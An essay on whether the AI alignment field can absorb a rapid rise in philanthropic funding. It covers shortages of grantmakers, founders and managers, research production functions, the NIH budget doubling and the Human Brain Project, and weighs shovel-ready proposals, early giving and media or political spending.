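A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can spend in a given time without a steep fall in quality. For alignment, it depends on having enough grantmakers to choose projects, founders to start organisations, managers to supervise new staff, and finished proposals that could begin at once. If any of these runs short, money goes unspent or funds weaker work. For example, a site for testing inspections would cost about $42 million a year, but its donor would also need 50 engineers, someone to lead them, and an adviser who could tell whether their plan was sound.

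Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The foundation was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Much of this money will reach researchers later, because a commitment can cover several years. For example, a $68 million grant to Epoch AI has to last three years.

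### Too few grantmakers

In late 2025 the foundation's technical AI safety team had three grant investigators. One of them expected the team to make over $140 million in grants that year, up from $40 million in 2024 (Mendel, 2025, *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*). A job notice from Open Philanthropy (2025), the foundation's earlier name, forecast over $130 million. At $47 million per investigator, a funder would need 43 investigators to give away $2 billion a year. A rough count in March 2026 found only 30 to 60 people worldwide whose job was to investigate and recommend AI safety grants.

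Forty-three is probably too low. The team had tripled during the year, so fewer than three people made some of those grants, and colleagues without technical training handled questions such as whether an organisation had a healthy board. In its hiring round, Coefficient Giving (2026) put the average at $10 million or more a year per grantmaker. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists the expected giving and AI safety staff of several funders, including Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises large donors, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit. Many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses.

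| Funder | Money in a year | Staff | Money per person | Staff needed for $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's technical team, 2025 | $140 million | 3 | $47 million | 43 |
| Coefficient, all AI safety, 2026 | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million | 140 |
| Longview, 2026 | $350 million | 13 | $27 million | 74 |
| Macroscopic, 2026 | $100 million | 8 | $12.5 million | 160 |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | $250 million | 2 | $125 million | 16 |

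The staff figures include managers and others who do not investigate grants, but most of these funders would still need far more people than one would estimate from the three-person team. The OpenAI Foundation is the exception, but its figure is an extrapolation and includes work on biosecurity and young people. The funders in the bulletin expected to give nearly $1.8 billion in total in 2026, though this counts some of the money twice. Spending $2 billion a year is therefore no longer a remote possibility.

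Mendel also reported that when the team tripled its staff, its grants roughly tripled and their impact per dollar stayed about the same. A colleague said this could happen because Mendel knew more about theory and interpretability than the rest of the team, so he found projects in those areas that they would have missed or taken longer to judge. A new grantmaker who opens up a neglected area can fund new projects there instead of settling for applications that others rejected.

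This is encouraging, but the team apparently grew from one investigator to three, which is weak evidence about growing from three to 43. The team also judged its own grants, mostly before the research had produced results. After three calls with the foundation, one commenter thought that most of its grantmakers lacked a technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. If so, they could have overlooked the same weaknesses before and after the expansion.

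Muehlhauser (2026) writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this puzzling. He could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and the fund's temporary grantmakers direct millions after a month or two of investigation.

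Muehlhauser replied that such organisations may want money from other donors, have plans that fall below Coefficient's standard, or be waiting to be reconsidered. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time identifying gaps in the field and recruiting people to fill them, which takes far longer than answering applications. He and Alexander could both be right, because a funder could make the obvious grants quickly and then run out of them. The five organisations would absorb $50 million, or 2.5% of $2 billion.

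Hiring more grantmakers is hard partly because few strong researchers want to leave research. When Mendel received his offer, the foundation had no other candidate left. Some of its successful grantmakers came straight from university, but it can hire only a limited number of new graduates before it needs more experienced people to manage them.

Coefficient has therefore tried to get more done with the staff it has. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The foundation took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for an institute he is setting up. Coefficient Giving's *How we use AI to speed up our work* describes a program that drafts a rough cost-effectiveness estimate from a grant idea, though an investigator still has to review the estimate.

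Larger grants probably save the most time. Resolution's $160 million grant exceeded what the technical team gave in all of 2025, and 13 grants of that size would use up $2 billion. But a funder can do this only if it can find 13 organisations that can each spend that much well.

### Founders and managers

Those organisations need founders. *AI safety’s biggest talent gap isn’t researchers* lists founders, programme managers and organisation leaders among the people the field most lacks, though nobody has published good figures on how many suitable founders exist. Muehlhauser accepted that founders are scarce too, but wrote that grantmakers can find more by searching longer and outside their own networks. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives, and the foundation hopes to attract staff from leading AI companies.

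Grantmakers can also encourage founders to be more ambitious. Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something bigger, and they founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove that software is correct. Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its accelerator programme. Investors evidently liked the company, but it isn't yet clear how much it will help with alignment.

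The shortage of managers may be harder to fix. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations with money still could not take on many beginners. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality of the work falls. Organisations therefore preferred candidates who could work almost independently, which makes it harder for beginners to gain the experience they need. AI tools may worsen the problem, because beginners often accept badly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice.

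The supply of managers could grow slowly. Suppose each manager supervises five people, and one in ten of those people becomes a manager each year. The number of managers then rises by 50% a year, and the field takes almost six years to grow tenfold. If only one in 20 becomes a manager each year, tenfold growth takes about ten years. Funders could shorten this by hiring managers from other fields, but many of those managers would first have to learn which alignment work is worth doing.

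Kairos is growing much faster. It doubled in size in six months and planned to double again in the next six. If it does, at least three-quarters of its staff will have joined within the past year. That may be manageable for an organisation that runs events and supports university groups, but it would probably be much harder for a research team whose new members need close supervision.

### What ten times the researchers would produce

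Even with enough managers, ten times as many researchers may not produce ten times as much. Economists often use a research production function to describe this:

output ∝ S^λ

Here *S* is the number of researchers working at the same time, and λ (lambda) measures how much their total output grows as *S* increases. If λ is 1, ten times the researchers produce ten times the output. At λ = 0.75 they produce 5.6 times as much, and at 0.5 only 3.2 times. λ can be below 1 because people duplicate each other's work, turn to weaker ideas once others have taken the best ones, or are less suited to the work than those who came first.

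The formula also implies that spending a budget faster produces less research. Suppose a donor can pay for 100 researchers for ten years or 1,000 researchers for one year. Both options buy 1,000 years of work, but the larger group produces only 32% as much as the smaller one if λ is 0.5, and 56% as much if λ is 0.75. Accepting that loss makes sense if dangerous AI systems may arrive within two years, because most of the smaller group's results would come too late.

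Nobody has measured λ for alignment. Estimates that the economist Samuel Kortum cited in 1993 suggest that companies that spend 1% more on research get about 0.1% to 0.6% more patents. This would put λ below 0.75 and perhaps well below 0.5. However, patents are a poor guide to a young field with many unexplored ideas. Part of any budget increase also goes into higher pay, as Goolsbee found, so the number of researchers, *S*, grows more slowly than the budget.

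Mendel's report suggests a higher λ. If the number of researchers the team funded tripled along with its grants, impact per dollar should have fallen by 24% at λ = 0.75 and by 42% at λ = 0.5. The team noticed no fall, though it might easily have missed one of 24% because most results are years away. Moretti's finding that inventors in larger clusters were slightly more productive also supports a higher λ. λ may be lower for AI researchers than for human ones if copies of one model keep trying the same ideas, as Claude did when it worked on sycophancy and power-seeking.

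### The doubling of the NIH budget

The best-known test of a rapid increase in research funding was in American medicine. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, an increase of almost 15% a year. The budget then nearly stopped growing, and by 2008 inflation had reduced its purchasing power by about a tenth.

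Universities had meanwhile hired scientists and built laboratories, and the new scientists needed grants. Applications for research grants rose from about 24,000 in 1998 to 46,000 in 2006, while the success rate fell from 31% to 20%. The NIH made about 9,100 new awards in 2006, fewer than the 10,400 in 2003, although its budget was slightly larger.

Grants that last several years explain much of this. Suppose a fund spends $100 million a year on four-year grants, and $25 million of that becomes free for new grants each year. If its budget rises to $200 million, it can start new grants worth $125 million a year. If the budget then stays at $200 million, only $25 million becomes free in each of the next three years. A young scientist who applies one year after the increase competes for a fifth as much new money as was available the year before, even though the fund's budget hasn't fallen. The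 NIH grew more gradually, but its applicants ran into the same problem.

In 2007 the biophysicist Frederick Sachs found no jump in American biomedical publications to match the extra money from the doubling. This is only weak evidence that the money achieved little, because good research can take years to appear and a count of papers ignores their quality. The harm to young scientists is clearer. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen used the episode to warn against doubling other research budgets so quickly.

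Alignment could repeat this pattern on a smaller scale. Funders are paying for more fellowships and larger organisations in 2026, and those fellows will want jobs and grants in 2027 and 2028. If donations only stay level, many of them may find that organisations have already committed their money to earlier hires. A funder can reduce this risk by keeping money in reserve for later applicants, or by spending part of a windfall on one-off purchases such as equipment.

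### The Human Brain Project

Europe's Human Brain Project had trouble for other reasons. The neuroscientist Henry Markram wanted to simulate the entire human brain in a computer, and the European Union chose his proposal as one of two scientific "flagships" that would each receive about €1 billion over ten years. The project began in October 2013. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott it, and hundreds more signed later. Many thought the goal was premature, and they also objected to a plan to remove cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the project's core programme.

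An independent committee reviewed the dispute and recommended a different management structure in 2015. Scientists who ran the project had also helped decide how to divide its money, some of which went to their own laboratories. The project replaced its leadership and shifted towards building shared tools for brain research. When it ended in 2023, it had produced detailed brain maps, a computing platform called EBRAINS and thousands of papers, but no simulation of a whole human brain.

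The Human Brain Project had spent about €607 million, well below the original figure. That averages roughly €390,000 a year for each of 155 institutions over ten years. Many university groups could easily absorb that much, so an excess of money does not explain the dispute. The EU had committed to an ambitious plan before the field agreed it was worth pursuing.

Alignment researchers disagree at least as much about their methods, so a funder that built a €60 million-a-year programme around one researcher's vision could provoke the same revolt. The European Commission did pay for the project in stages, which gave it a chance to change course. An alignment funder could do the same and ask reviewers with no stake in the programme to decide whether each stage should go ahead.

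### Writing proposals in advance

People could prepare plans now for a large budget that might arrive suddenly. *Why We Need More Shovel-Ready AI Notkilleveryoneism Megaproject Proposals* makes this case for research meant to stop AI from killing everyone. Politicians frightened by AI might spend a trillion dollars on a vague "AI safety moonshot". The money would attract talented people, so the main shortage would be of finished proposals. Groups with little interest in the worst dangers would submit polished plans and win most of the funding.

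A "shovel-ready" proposal could begin within weeks and would name the people to start it. It might also help attract funding, since politicians hear many bold ideas but few detailed plans. Paying 20 teams $50,000 each to write such proposals would cost $1 million, or 0.05% of a $2 billion budget. Even one good project that started a year earlier as a result could justify the cost.

However, a proposal is of little use without someone to carry it out. The essayist felt unqualified to write one and asked readers how to find collaborators. One reader, who was also looking for collaborators, suggested AI systems that could inspect a rival's computers without revealing its secrets. A commenter on *What's wrong with grantmaking* had spent five to eight years pitching ideas, hoping others would take them up, and called this exasperating.

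ARIA's largest Safeguarded AI award was out of date before anyone received it, and a megaproject proposal written today could be obsolete before any government funds it. If officials choose proposals mainly for their polish, researchers will learn to write impressive documents, which is a form of Goodharting. A funder could avoid some of these problems by paying a likely founder for three months of planning, so that the person who writes the proposal is ready to run the project.

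### Giving sooner

Another response is to give money before the largest donations arrive, so that organisations can grow in time to use them. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years, because hiring and planning take time whatever the budget.

The production function gives a rough idea of how much more early money achieves. Suppose an organisation will have $2 million this year and $20 million next year, and its output depends on its budget in the same way that research output depends on *S*. At λ = 0.5, an extra $200,000 achieves about three times as much this year as next year. At λ = 0.75, it achieves about 1.8 times as much, and at λ = 1, the timing makes no difference. The calculation leaves out the value of having trained staff in place next year, which would strengthen the case for giving early.

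Much of this advantage disappears if other donors act on it too. Coefficient has roughly tripled its commitments in a year, so its grantees are already less short of money. Most of the Anthropic employees' shares may become available from spring 2027, which leaves very little time to prepare. The argument now applies mainly to the new donors, who could give in the first year or two instead of leaving the money in donor-advised funds for decades.

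Early giving can also do harm if the expected donations never come, as the Future Fund's grantees found in 2022. An organisation that doubles its staff because it hopes for donations from Anthropic's employees would face the same danger if AI shares collapsed. Donors can protect it by covering two or three years of the new salaries in advance, though the same money will then support fewer people. A donor who waits may also learn which organisations do good work, and the foundation is so short of staff that it could investigate many early grants only briefly.

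### Spending the surplus on media and politics

Some people in AI safety would spend much of the new money on films, advertising and political campaigns. A major Hollywood film can cost $200 million to $300 million to make and promote, and Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign spent about $1.1 billion. These industries already employ experienced managers, so they could spend billions without waiting for new alignment researchers. Supporters also argue that companies have little reason to adopt costly safety methods unless the law requires them to, and that voters who mildly favour AI regulation rarely act on that view.

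Spending money quickly does not guarantee an audience, though. *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about AI risk, sold only about $713,000 of tickets in the United States. Money does not reliably change votes either. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 49 field experiments, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no persuasive effect in American general elections. They did find effects in some primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where people cannot simply follow their party. AI regulation may resemble these contests until the parties settle their positions on it, but a huge campaign by one side's donors could make that happen sooner.

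American law also restricts political spending. Charities, including donor-advised funds, cannot support election candidates and can do only limited lobbying. A large share of the new wealth is already in such funds or destined for them, and Anthropic has ruled out political spending from its Public Benefit Fund. Lobbying would not absorb billions in any case, since the AI industry spent about $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and a donor whose money is free of these restrictions could match that with about a twentieth of $2 billion.

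Films and advertisements can also frighten people without telling them what to support. Public pressure might produce a careful system of inspections or a badly written law that burdens alignment researchers and leaves the largest companies alone. A donor who still favoured a campaign could run advertisements in 20 randomly chosen cities and compare them with 20 others after three months. The comparison should measure calls to members of Congress and support for specific bills, since general worry about AI is already widespread.
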